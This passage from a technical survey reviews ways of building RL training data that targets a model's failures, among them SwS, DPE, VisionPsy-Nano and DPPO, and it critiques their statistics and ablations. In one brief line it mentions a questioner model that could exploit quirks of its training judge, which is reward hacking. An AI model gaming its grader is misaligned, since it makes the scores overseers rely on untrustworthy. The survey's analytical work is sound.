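| Ordinary RLVR, run for longer | 24.6% | 21.2% |
| More attempts at struggling problems | 21.7% | 18.7% |
| Variants of easier problems | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| Variants of struggling problems | 27.9% | 22.0% |

On six tests, training on variants of problems the model struggled with beat training on variants of easier problems by 5.1 points and longer ordinary training by 3.3. Without the two AIME tests, those leads shrink to 2.6 and 0.8. Checkpoint selection probably explains part of the drop, since SwS picked each run's checkpoint by its average score on AIME 2024 and 2025. Training on variants of easier problems did worse than longer ordinary training, which is good evidence that adding just any synthetic problems isn't enough.

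The gains didn't extend to the paper's broader set of nine benchmarks, where the method averaged 57.9% against 58.6% for ordinary RLVR. On MATH-500, accuracy dropped from 87.0% to 75.6%. All the answers in the training set were whole numbers, and the paper suggests that writing more problems of the same form made the policy overfit to them. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer raised MATH-500 accuracy to 88.6%.

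In other settings too, problems aimed at a model's failures have mostly worked better than an equal number of random ones. *MathSmith* (2025) writes ten variants of each question in a practice set, built around the concepts behind the wrong answers, and reports higher accuracy than with the same number of randomly sampled problems, especially on harder tests. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) revises a model's prompts together with its data. Examples written from randomly chosen training instances lowered the model's score by 1.8 points, and adding a memory of past failures then raised it by 5.9 points.

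The clearest counterexample comes from continued pretraining, in which a model trains on more text instead of attempting problems. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) retrieves text that matches the places where a model's reasoning fails. Training on this text beat training on the same amount of generic text, but for a model that had already had some specialised training, 35 million tokens from a curated maths corpus did equally well on GSM8K. The paper concludes that where a good corpus on the subject exists, using it takes fewer resources. Such corpora exist for school and competition maths.

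### The way a problem is written matters too

SwS has a model recombine concepts, but a trainer could also just show a strong model the failed problem with its solution and ask for variations. Lu and colleagues compared this direct approach with a more elaborate one, using the same starting problems for both. *MagicBeanStalk* works in four steps:

1. A strong model, the teacher, solves a hard problem and breaks it into up to three easier subproblems, then breaks those down in the same way.
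2. A weaker model gets the subproblems as worked examples and attempts the original again. If they don't help it, the teacher has to find a different breakdown.
3. The teacher writes harder variants of the smallest subproblems and combines them, level by level, into a new full-sized problem with the same structure as the original.
4. Only problems that the policy solves between one and seven times in eight stay, and at least one correct answer must finish within the token limit.

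The second step checks that the extracted skills are relevant to the failure, which addresses a possible complaint about SwS's loosely related geometry problems. In a separate test on 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had always failed, giving the model one simpler subproblem with its solution let it solve 78 of them at least once and raised its average accuracy on the 98 from zero to 46.9%.

In the matched comparison, Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b for one epoch on each set and averaged its scores over four competition tests. The average was 65.3% with the starting problems, 63.9% with direct variations and 69.2% with *MagicBeanStalk*. The starting problems included medium ones to make training on them a fair alternative. A judge model's ratings explain the weak result for direct variations. Only 3% of them both kept the original's reasoning and counted as truly new, compared with 20%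 of the structured problems.

The comparison doesn't test targeting, because all three sets started from the same problems. It does show that shallow writing can turn well-chosen failures into training data no better than existing problems. Lu and colleagues also selected the medium problems from the existing pool of about 78,000 without writing any new ones. This scored 67.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 66.8% for direct variations, 69.8% for the structured problems and 61.2% for the untrained model.

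Some of that gain came from finishing answers within 16,000 tokens, the limit used both in training and for those scores. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the untrained model rose to 75.9% and the trained one to 77.4%, which cut the lead from more than eight points to 1.5. On a set of 47 very hard competition problems, the lead was 11 points at both limits.

### Harder synthetic problems keep helping for longer

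SwS accepts synthetic problems with pass rates from 25% to 75%. Liang and colleagues tested whether a narrower range would be better by building three sets of 40,000 problems for Qwen2.5-7B and training on each set, together with the original problems, for 200 steps. The policy had solved problems in the simple set in five to seven of eight attempts, those in the medium set in three to five, and those in the hard set in one to four.

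The simple set gave the best scores at first on every benchmark, including the competition tests, but then stopped helping. The medium and hard sets raised accuracy more slowly but for longer, the hard set longest of all. The sets are less different than their names suggest because their ranges overlap, so a problem solved four times in eight could be in either the medium or the hard set. The pattern resembles the GSM8K curriculum, where somewhat harder problems still added accuracy after medium ones had stopped doing so. A run of 200 steps is too short to show whether the hard set would also stop helping.

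### Without a stronger model

The main experiments use QwQ-32B to write the answer keys. When the policy is already among the best models, no stronger model exists to do this, so Liang and colleagues tried replacing QwQ-32B.

In one version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the answer keys for a Qwen2.5-7B policy that had finished its first round of training, and the SwS paper describes the answer-key model as the weaker of the two. After training on these answers, the policy rose from 92.0% to 93.6% on GSM8K and from 13.8% to 17.5% on AIME 2024, and it beat the weaker model in six of the seven MATH subjects.

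The "weaker" answer-writer was, however, ahead of the policy on GSM8K and in six of the seven MATH subjects, by as much as 10 points in counting and probability. It was behind by 3.8 points in geometry, and its 7.2% on AIME 2024 was about half the policy's score. The policy's largest subject gains came where the answer-writer was clearly better, such as precalculus and number theory. The result shows that one model can teach another what it is good at, and that the filters remove most of its errors. It is much less informative about training a model that is ahead everywhere.

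In the other version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct itself found its weaknesses, wrote and rated the new problems, and labelled the answers. It averaged 57.8% over the eight benchmarks, against 56.6% with continued training. That average again uses one-pass AIME scores, on which the two were level. Over 32 passes, the self-taught policy scored 1.8 points lower on AIME 2024 and 4.5 lower on AIME 2025, and using those scores cuts the overall gain from 1.2 points to 0.4. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower AIME scores to replacing part of the original training data, which was already tailored to AIME, with synthetic problems.

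The appendix gives other likely causes. The model rated its own draft problems more leniently than an outside model would have, and it solved nearly half of them on every attempt, which left only 31% at a suitable difficulty. Its answers to very hard problems were often inconsistent, so the filters tended to remove those problems.

One limitation the paper states is the compute needed to run a large problem-writing model and a strong reasoning model. Part of that compute can be estimated. Of a million drafts, up to about 217,000 pass the quality rating, and QwQ-32B writes several long answers to each of those. The policy then attempts every problem on which QwQ-32B's answers agree eight times, for up to 1.7 million attempts in all. The whole second stage generates about 4.9 million rollouts, again assuming that the batch size counts problems.

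Liang and colleagues also study only reinforcement learning and leave open whether the same pipeline would help fine-tuning on worked solutions. They suggest that future work look for weaknesses using measures other than the accuracy of final answers. They caution that open models may not write problems complex enough to challenge a strong policy, and they question how useful even the Llama-written problems in their main experiments are for tests as hard as AIME.

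## Diagnosing vision-language models between training rounds: DPE

SwS identifies a policy's weaknesses from the log of one long training run. Diagnostic-driven Progressive Evolution (DPE) gives the policy a short test, trains it on new questions that target its weaknesses, and tests it again. *From Blind Spots to Gains* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPE for vision-language models, which need new images as well as new questions. A policy that misreads unusual charts, for example, needs to see more of them, so DPE also finds images on the web and edits them.

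Three rounds of DPE raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eleven benchmarks from 57.29 to 59.29. Three rounds of VisPlay, a rival method without diagnosis, reached 58.33. On the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, DPE raised the average from 65.64 to 68.04. These gains are small, so it matters how much noise there is in the benchmarks and in the 200-question test that guides each round.

### One round of DPE

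A round goes as follows:

1. The policy answers 200 questions, which DPE draws at random from Vision-SR1-47K, a set of about 47,000 questions about images.
2. A larger model, Qwen-VL-Max, grades the reasoning and the final answer, and reduces the grade to a single correctness score.
3. DPE computes the policy's accuracy in each of 12 image categories: geometry, medical images, statistical charts, text-heavy images, flow diagrams, formulas, maps, natural scenes, everyday objects, artworks, architecture and "others".
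4. Qwen-VL-Max reads the wrong answers in each category and summarises the recurring mistakes, such as ignoring the units on a chart's axis or skipping lines of text. It also writes instructions for the question writers.
5. Each category gets a quota of new questions, and a team of AI agents fills the quotas.
6. The policy trains on the new questions with GRPO, and the next round starts with a fresh test.

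DPE sets each category's quota by giving it a weight based on its accuracy range, then dividing by the sum of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight is 3 below 40% accuracy, 2 from 40% to 70%, and 1 above 70%. If two categories fall in the lowest range, four in the middle and six in the highest, the weights add up to 20. Out of 1,000 new questions, each category in the lowest range gets 150, each in the middle gets 100 and each in the highest gets 50. SwS also sets budgets by failure rate, but it counts failures over the whole training set.

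Four agents then build the questions one at a time. A planner picks a category whose quota isn't full and specifies the picture and the question, for instance a bar chart with a legend and a numerical answer with its unit. A second agent searches the web, keeps the three most relevant pictures, checks their resolution and type, and if necessary crops them, adds text or stitches several together. A third writes the question and its answer key. The fourth rejects the result if it belongs to the wrong category, can't be answered from the picture, has an answer that a verifier couldn't check, or breaks the required format. The planner then tries again.

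These agents ran on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max, all far stronger than the policy. VisPlay instead uses the policy's own base model to write questions and answer keys. DPE's policy still learns only from its own attempts, but stronger models choose what it practises and decide what counts as correct, so comparing the two methods also measures the value of that help.

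Before training, DPE drops the questions that are too easy or too hard for the policy. Jia and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the distance between the starting policy and the best policy for a question under GRPO's KL penalty. Their bound is p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate and β is the weight of the penalty. This is actually an approximation that holds only when β is large. The exact distance is ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the exact distance is 4.3, while their supposed lower bound is 12.5. At that β, the exact distance is largest at a pass rate of about 0.1, so by this argument DPE should keep much harder questions than it does. The size of the gradient is a better reason for preferring medium difficulty.

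*Learning What to Practice* (2026) applies diagnosis between rounds to text-only models, with diagnosing models that range from 4 to 235 billion parameters.

### What 200 questions can reveal

Two hundred questions spread over 12 categories come to about 17 per category. If the policy's true accuracy in a category is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy over n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

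At p = 0.5 and n = 17, the standard error is 12 percentage points. The 95% range therefore runs from about 26% to 74%, which is too wide for a useful estimate.

If a policy's true accuracy is 50% in each of 12 categories and each measurement has a standard error of 12 points, the best and worst measured accuracies will be about 40 points apart on average. The diagnosis would then include strengths and weaknesses that do not exist. If one category has a true accuracy of 50% and another 60%, the test puts them in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

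Grouping categories into accuracy ranges hides small errors in measured accuracy, but not errors this large. With the illustrative cut-offs at 40% and 70%, a category with a true accuracy of 50% lands in the wrong range about one time in four. It usually lands in the lower range, where it gets 50% more questions than it should.

Accuracy estimates are noisier for rare categories because DPE draws the 200 questions at random. A category that makes up 2% of the pool gets about four questions, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is 25 percentage points.

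The written summaries are based on even less evidence. A category at 50% accuracy yields eight or nine wrong answers, and one at 80% yields three or four. A mistake that affects one question in 200 across the pool has a 37% chance of not appearing in the test and only an 8% chance of appearing three or more times, which is about the minimum for a pattern.

The diagnosis is still useful. Eight wrong answers about charts are real failures, and a strong model can write sensible questions from them even if charts aren't the policy's worst category. Each round also draws a new sample, so a bad quota in one round doesn't carry over to the next. But a larger test would easily improve the diagnosis. About 1,200 questions, spread evenly across categories, would bring the standard error down to five points. Having a 7-billion-parameter policy answer them takes little compute compared with having o3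 and similar models write and check thousands of new ones.

Another remedy is to share measurements between related questions. *Wiki-R1* links image questions that draw on similar encyclopaedia articles and uses observed pass rates to estimate those of linked questions that the policy hasn't attempted. This reduces noise as long as linked questions are similarly hard for the policy.

### Three rounds and eleven benchmarks

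VisPlay, the rival in the main comparison, comes from He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*. Two copies of one model play different roles. The questioner sees a picture and writes a question about it. The reasoner answers the question several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the key. If c is the share of attempts that agree with that key, the questioner's reward is

1 − |2c − 1|

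minus a penalty for resembling its other questions about the same picture. If five attempts in ten agree, the reward is 1, and if nine agree it is 0.2. The reasoner then trains with GRPO on questions where c lies between 0.25 and 0.75. So VisPlay aims at medium difficulty but has no idea which skills the policy lacks, and its pictures never change. The reward is also highest where the key is least certain. By He and colleagues' own estimate, 72% of the keys were right in the first round and 61% in the third.

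The fewer questions a benchmark has, the more easily chance can produce a difference in scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same N questions once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about √(A(1 − A)/N), where A is the accuracy of either one. The last column below uses this rule to show how large a difference must be before chance is an unlikely explanation (1.96 standard errors). The sizes of the two chart sets come from *START* (2025), a paper on chart understanding. The MMMU scores are all multiples of 1/900, which indicates that the set has 900 questions.

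| Benchmark | Questions | Untrained | VisPlay, round 3 | DPE, round 3 | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (reasoning about scientific charts) | 1,000 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 40.9 | 3.0 |
| ChartQA (simpler charts) | 2,500 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 1.3 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 900 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 3.2 |
| MathVerse (maths diagrams) | about 2,600 | 43.1 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 1.9 |
| MathVision (competition maths) | about 3,000 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 1.6 |
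| Average of all eleven | | 57.29 | 58.33 | 59.29 | |

DPE's gain over the untrained model exceeds sampling noise on CharXiv and, barely, on MMMU and MathVerse. Its gains on the other two benchmarks are within noise. Against VisPlay, only the gain on CharXiv exceeds noise. This is unsurprising, since a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often just sampling noise (*evalci*, 2026).

The averages are less noisy. By the same rule, the difference between two eleven-benchmark averages has a standard error of roughly half a point, so a gain of 2.0 over the untrained model is very probably real. DPE's lead of 0.96 over VisPlay is about two standard errors, and DPE was ahead on all eleven benchmarks in the third round. But the rule doesn't account for variation between training runs, and the table has only one run of each method. In DataFlex-RL, two control configurations that should have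 been equivalent ended 0.77 points apart. DPE probably beats VisPlay here, but the margin is unknown, and the stronger question writers could account for the whole lead.

The two papers also report different scores for the model before VisPlay training. In He and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 23.1% on MMMU before VisPlay, which is worse than guessing on four-choice questions, and 38.3% after. Jia and colleagues measured 53.1% before and 54.9% after. On HallusionBench, a yes-or-no test of whether models describe things that aren't in the picture, VisPlay's gain was 25 points in He and colleagues' tests and three in Jia and colleagues'. The most likely explanation is that He and colleagues' setup gave the model no credit for many correct answers before VisPlay, so training partly taught it to answer in a form the grader accepted.

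On Qwen3-VL-8B, 1.8 points of the 2.4-point gain came in the first round. The score on one benchmark, MMStar, rose by 10.9 points, almost all in that round. Without MMStar, the gain over three rounds is about 1.6 points. Before this training, the Qwen3 model was two points behind the older Qwen2.5 on MMStar, although it was 12 points ahead on MMMU. Something particular to MMStar, such as the answer format, may have been holding it back. Jia and colleagues didn't run VisPlay on this model, so there is no way to tell whether diagnosis helped it.

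The DPE paper also reports that its training raises Qwen3-VL-8B's average on seven benchmarks from 61.4 to 64.4, above the 61.9 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and concludes that good data matters more than size. But the 8B model was already within 0.5 points of the 72B model before DPE began, so most of its catching up came from Qwen's newer training.

A comparison with training on a fixed dataset supports DPE better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on a fixed set of 47,000 questions scored 54.8% on MMMU and 68.8% on MathVista, a test of maths in pictures. With DPE, it scored 56.4% and 69.5% after training on a few thousand questions (the paper gives the total as about 4,000 in one place and 3,000 in another). The differences in accuracy are within noise, but matching the result with about a fifteenth of the data is still useful when rollouts take up most of the compute. That saving has to be weighed against running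 four large models and an image editor.

### Without diagnosis, and without new pictures

The most direct evidence for diagnosis is a run that leaves it out and keeps the rest of the pipeline. Accuracy on CharXiv after each round was:

| Version | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPE | 36.8 | 37.7 | 38.1 | 40.91 |
| Without diagnosis | 36.8 | 36.7 | 37.5 | 36.7 |
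| Without image search and editing | 36.8 | – | – | 38.1 |

The final gap between the first two rows is 4.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, which is a respectable result for one benchmark. Strong question writers also don't seem to be enough by themselves, because the version without diagnosis ended where it started. The gap between full DPE and the version without new pictures is 2.8 points, just under the three that the rule requires.

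However, DPE's CharXiv score of 40.91 seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper. CharXiv has 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, so every score should be a multiple of 0.1, as the ten other CharXiv scores in the main table are. The eleven scores listed for DPE's third round average 59.51, but the table gives 59.29. In every other column, the printed average matches the listed scores to within 0.02. A CharXiv score of 38.5 would make the average 59.29. This doesn't prove that 38.5 is the real score, and Jia and colleagues use 40.91 consistently in their discussion. If the real score is 38.5, the gap between full DPE and the version without diagnosis shrinks to 1.8 points and the gap to the version without new pictures shrinks to 0.4, both within noise.

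The differences in the MathVision ablation are too small to show whether diagnosis or new pictures help. Full DPE scored 26.51%, compared with 25.99% without diagnosis and 26.18% without new pictures. On about 3,000 questions, the largest difference is 16 questions. Jia and colleagues interpret small changes between rounds as evidence that the diagnosis works. For example, they point out that the first diagnosis raised the share of charts and text-heavy pictures, and that the CharXiv score then rose from 36.8% to 37.7%. That is a difference of nine questions, well within what chance could produce.

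Even if the gain is real, the ablation removes the quotas and the failure summaries together, so it can't separate their effects. Because the category accuracies are noisy, it would be useful to know whether most of the gain comes from the summaries. A run with the same summaries and either equal or random quotas would test this.

Jia and colleagues sampled 200 questions per round and had three models rate their clarity, solvability and correctness from 1 to 5. DPE's questions averaged 4.96, 4.74 and 4.80 in the three rounds, and VisPlay's averaged 3.74, 3.75 and 3.32. The comparison may favor DPE because the raters, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are three of the four models that wrote its questions. Still, some of VisPlay's questions are clearly flawed. One is multiple-choice but has no choices, and another can't be answered from its picture.

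### Testing the whole pool, then hunting: VisionPsy-Nano

A sample of 200 will miss rare failures regardless of the quotas. Two other projects search for failures on a much larger scale. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) trained a 460-million-parameter vision-language model, small enough to run on a phone, first on a broad mixture of data and then on the skills that phone users need most. They diagnosed it after the second stage.

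Their first method, *passive mining*, has the model answer every item in the training pool. Rules grade the structured answers, and a larger model judges the open-ended ones. The pipeline keeps an item if the model gets it wrong and the answer key looks reliable. The mixture for the second training stage alone held 7.5 million examples, so a mistake that affects one item in 200 turns up tens of thousands of times, and sampling error is not a concern.

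The problem is bias. The model had already trained on much of this data, some of it for several epochs, so it may have memorised answers to questions without having the skills they test. The items it still fails are certainly hard for it, but its accuracy on the pool is a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. Testing on a pool also can't reveal weaknesses that the pool doesn't cover.

The second method, *active discovery*, looks outside the existing questions. A teacher model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B, writes new ones about images from 52 sources. The sampler draws an image from source s with probability proportional to

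ε/|S| + (1 − ε) × r_s

where |S| is the number of sources, r_s is the model's failure rate on source s so far, and ε = 0.35 is the share reserved for exploration. As printed, the formula doesn't deliver that share. The failure rates of 52 sources add up to something like 40, so the exploration term would account for only about 1% of the draws. It works as described if the failure rates are first scaled to add up to one. With that scaling and an average failure rate of 60%, a source on which the model fails 90% of the time supplies 2.5% of the images, and one on which it fails 30% of the time supplies 1.3%. The sampler leans towards weak spots without abandoning the rest.

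For each image, the teacher writes up to four questions that target the model's known weaknesses. The model answers them, and the teacher grades the answers using the image. After every round of 21 images, the teacher reads the 40 latest failures and rewrites a list of weaknesses, which guides the next round's questions.

The catalogue began with 13 weaknesses Hashmi and colleagues had found by hand. Over 300 rounds, the teacher wrote 18,148 questions. The model failed or partly failed 78% of the 17,811 the teacher managed to grade. The teacher rewrote all 13 entries in more specific terms. For example, "Misreads prices, times and codes" became a list of particular errors, including reading "35%" as "39". It also added 24 new entries. Eight of these fell into seven categories missing from the original list, including hallucinations, refusals and oddities such as gibberish in simple arithmetic.

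All 24 new entries had appeared by round 51, and almost 11,000 further graded questions added none. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the catalogue fills up within a few dozen rounds. The catalogue may equally have stopped growing because this teacher could detect no more kinds of failure, especially since every failure had to fit one of 19 fixed labels. They acknowledge that the catalogue omits failures the teacher can't detect.

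The 78% also doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the teacher picked the images and wrote the questions to make it fail. A trainer setting quotas needs to know both what goes wrong and how often. Active discovery is good at finding the failures, and a random sample like DPE's, if it were larger, would show how often they occur.

### What the mined failures were worth

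None of these failures went into GRPO. They are used later, in the third and fifth of five stages. In the third, the teacher writes step-by-step explanations, rewordings and harder variants for the items the model failed, and the model trains on them by imitation (supervised fine-tuning). The kinds of data the teacher writes depend on the weaknesses in the catalogue. This training produces six specialist models, one per weak area, and the fourth stage merges their weights into a single model. Imitation works even on questions the model always fails, which give GRPO nothing to learn from.

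Hashmi and colleagues tested whether targeting helped by training other specialists on the same amount of random data. They compared the best specialist of each kind with the model both started from.

| Model | Documents and text | Perception | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the third stage | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Best specialist, random data | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
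| Best specialist, failure-guided data | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |

Failure-guided data did better in all four areas, but only the 2.2-point gap in documents is larger than one point. In the other three areas, the failure-guided specialist stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. The control also doesn't isolate the effect of diagnosis, because the failure-guided mixtures contain explanations by a much stronger model and public datasets that the team chose to suit each weak area. Random questions about documents, with explanations by the same stronger model, would have made a fairer comparison.

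Over the whole project, the average on 17 benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 62.3. Broad training in the first stage added 5.1 points, the second stage added 1.3, and the specialists and the merge added the remaining 1.0.

In the fifth stage, the mined data had a much clearer effect. Small models sometimes loop, repeating a phrase until they reach the length limit. Hashmi and colleagues ran the merged model several times on each prompt, paired an answer that ended cleanly with one that looped, and trained the model to prefer the clean one. On a separate test of 395 prompts that call for long answers, the number that produced loops fell from 17 to 1, far more than chance would explain. The benchmark average didn't change. The earlier stages had raised the number of loops from 4 to 17 while benchmark scores improved. Looping didn't lower those scores because short benchmark answers end before a loop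 can start. DPE's diagnosis would probably have missed the problem too, because it records only whether the answer to a benchmark-style question is right.

A second version of the model, trained to use fewer tokens per image, went from 6 loops to 2. That drop could be due to chance, though it is in the same direction as the earlier result.

### A questioner that learns where a model fails

The teacher in VisionPsy-Nano uses its own notes to improve its questions, but its parameters stay fixed. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang et al., 2026) instead trains the questioner with GRPO, rewarding it for questions that make the frozen model under test fail.

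The questioner sees a photograph and writes two questions about it. The frozen model answers, and a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, judges both sides. It first checks that each question is grammatical, asks one thing only, needs the picture and has an unambiguous answer. Then it checks the answer. An invalid question costs the questioner a penalty, and a valid question that the model answers correctly earns nothing. A valid question that the model gets wrong earns a reward that depends on its novelty, which has two parts:

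- One part is high if the question differs in meaning from the earlier questions about the same photograph that the model got wrong.
- The other part is 1/(1 + n), where n counts the stored questions that begin with the same two words. After nine questions that start with "How many", it is down to 0.1.

The reward for a given kind of question therefore falls as the questioner repeats it. In the ablations, the questioner without either novelty term made the model fail on 66.7% of valid questions, the highest rate, but its diagnosis was the least informative because it kept asking a narrow range of questions. With both terms, the failure rate was 47.6%, and the questions covered 126 skills instead of 108.

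Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes and, in the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. The target failed on 32.2% of the untrained questioner's valid questions. The best method that didn't use reinforcement learning reached a failure rate of 39.9%. Training the questioner on existing sets of hard questions before the reinforcement learning raised the rate to 50.7%.

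Early in training the questions were short and direct. Later ones described objects indirectly, for example by asking which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. The trained questioners found 11 skills that no other method had covered, including spotting damage and identifying which parts connect. The target failed on about 50% of the questions testing these skills, which Jain and colleagues call substantially more than the 47.6% overall. But a skill needs only 21 questions to count, and a failure rate measured on 21 questions has a standard error of 11 points, so this comparison doesn't show that the new skills are harder.

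With the 3-billion-parameter questioner, failure rates on logos and road signs stayed at roughly 40% to 60% for target models of 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The failure rate on detecting fine differences fell from 58% for the smallest target to 12% for the largest, which belongs to a newer generation. A trainer might reasonably spend effort on logos and road signs and expect a better base model to reduce failures on fine differences.

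For the reported rates, Jain and colleagues replaced the training judge with Gemini 3 Flash, so that the questioner couldn't benefit from quirks it had learned to exploit in the training judge. They then checked Gemini against Amazon Mechanical Turk annotators, with five annotations per example. Gemini and the annotators agreed on whether a question was valid in 80% of 2,000 cases, and on whether the target had failed in 75% of 1,200. When about half the answers are wrong, two judges guessing at random would agree half the time, so 75% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though Jain and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. That is good enough to rank methods whose failure rates differ by eight points or more, provided that the errors affect all methods equally, but it would be poor for an answer key.

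Jain and colleagues ask in their introduction how such failures could improve the models, but they report no retraining on them. *FuzzingRL* (2026) trains a question generator in a similar way and reports that the target's accuracy falls from one iteration to the next. This again measures the generator's progress, not any repair of the target.

Retraining on these questions with GRPO would require a reliable answer key for each one. The trainer would also have to sample several answers to each question from the policy to find the questions it sometimes gets right, because a single wrong answer isn't enough to estimate the pass rate. Rewarding the questioner only when the model fails encourages it to write questions the model never answers correctly.

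## Teaching cases on which every attempt fails: Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization

No sampler can help the policy learn a question that it fails on every attempt, because the rewards in each group of attempts have zero variance. The trainer has to sample more attempts, make the question easier, add a hint, or train the policy on a worked solution, called a *demonstration*.

Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization (DPPO), a November 2025 method for vision-language models that guide robots, uses demonstrations to teach the questions that the policy always fails. A reinforcement learning phase finds these questions, and a supervised phase trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations. The other options need less outside material but also have limits.

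### More attempts, easier questions and hints

More attempts help little when successes are very rare. At a pass rate of 0.001, a group of 64 rollouts contains a success only 6% of the time, and a single success gives a noisy update. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the variance of the part of the update estimated from successes is inversely proportional to their number, so an estimate from one success has four times the variance of an estimate from four. *CERO* (2026), which reallocates rollouts across questions and training steps, raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by only 0.4 to 1.7 points over GRPO on three models.

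In the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer makes hard questions easier by attaching the opening of a worked solution's reasoning, so the policy only has to finish it. The trainer shortens that opening as the policy improves. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model itself reads the answer key and writes a hint in advance, and the trainer uses the hint only if the pass rate is zero.

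In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write hints. When all eight of the policy's attempts at a question fail, the second model reads the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The policy makes eight new attempts with each hint, and the eight made with the best hint replace the failed ones.

A hint can produce successes without teaching anything, for instance by doing the hard step itself. Xia and colleagues therefore measure *hint reliance*, ρ. For each correct answer, they take the log of how many times more likely the policy is to write it with the hint than without, then average. They prove that

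p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

where p_h is the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it. If half the hinted attempts succeed and ρ = 3, the policy must solve the original question at least 2.5% of the time. But the hint-writer's reward uses reliance per token, and the guarantee depends on the total. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token answer has ρ = 10, and the guaranteed pass rate drops to about 0.002%.

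One of the paper's examples shows that a hint can nearly give away the answer without being caught. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The paper presents the trained writer's hint as conceptual guidance, but it includes the remark that the result is "just above 25", and the answer is exactly 25.

Learned hints raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six maths tests from 41.1% with GRPO to 44.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 21.9% to 24.6%. Each training step took 2.6 times as long as with GRPO for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama. Both methods ran for 500 steps, so the comparison doesn't show how well GRPO would have scored with the extra compute.

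### One round of deliberate practice

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization*, used DPPO to turn Qwen2.5-VL, at 7 and 72 billion parameters, into a model called Pelican-VL. Its questions are *embodied*, meaning that they concern acting in a physical space, such as where to put a cup down or what a robot should do next. One round works as follows:

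1. The policy attempts each question c several times, and the trainer records its success rate S_R(c), which is the pass rate under another name.
2. The trainer drops questions with a success rate of 1. It also caps the number with a success rate of 0, so that they never outnumber the questions the policy sometimes solves.
3. The policy trains on the rest with GRPO until progress stalls.
4. Every question that still has a success rate of 0 goes into a *weak set*, and a teacher model such as InternVL 3.5 writes reference solutions for it.
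5. The policy trains by imitation on the weak set, on related questions that test the same abilities, and on general questions meant to protect its other skills. The next round then starts with fresh measurements.

Suppose the pool has 4,000 questions that the policy always solves, 2,500 that it sometimes solves and 3,500 that it never solves. Step 2 keeps 5,000 questions, and the policy never solves half of them. Rewards for correct formatting and partial credit on some tasks can still produce a signal on those questions, but up to half of the rollouts may carry little information about how to solve the task.

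One of the paper's sample questions asks how far a box is from a wall, and the answer is about 0.5 metres. If the policy answers two metres on all eight attempts, the question may survive the cap and enter the GRPO phase, where the policy learns nothing about distance from it. The question then joins the weak set, and the policy imitates the teacher's solution along with solutions to other distance questions. If the policy solves the question on three of eight attempts in the next round, GRPO can train on it directly. Once the policy solves it on all eight, step 2 removes it.

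### When to stop and teach

To decide when progress has stalled, Zhang and colleagues compute a *stagnation score* for each question:

Δ(c) = min(1, |S_R(c) − previous S_R(c)| / ε)

S_S(c) = 1 − 4 × S_R(c) × (1 − S_R(c)) × Δ(c)

The constant ε is between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the task. The GRPO phase ends when the task's score, averaged over its questions, reaches 0.7.

With ε = 0.2, a question that goes from two passes in eight attempts to four has Δ = 1 and a score of 0. If it stays at four, its score is 1, the same as for a question the policy always solves or always fails. A question that has just had its first success in eight attempts scores 0.73, so on its own it would count as stalled.

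Chance also affects the score, because Δ counts any change as progress, even a fall. If a question's true pass rate stays at 0.5, two groups of eight attempts usually differ, and the question's average score is about 0.43. A task made up of such questions would never trigger the stop, even though the policy had stopped learning. In practice, the rule mostly counts questions that the policy always passes or always fails.

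The opposite problem arises on the policy's weakest tasks. If the policy never solves half of a task's questions and its passes on the rest are spread evenly between one and seven, the score starts at 0.625 or more, however fast the solvable half is changing. Such a task soon moves on to demonstrations. A trainer may want this, but it leaves GRPO little time to make the unsolved questions solvable indirectly. GRPO can do this. During the first GRPO phase, the number of multiple-choice questions of one spatial type that the 7-billion-parameter policy failed on all eight attempts dropped from 800 to 500.

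*Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025), a longer technical report on the same models, describes a different score with the same threshold. This score combines the share of validation rollouts that all succeed or all fail with the share of recent training steps in which a task's success rate did not change.

### Gains from round to round

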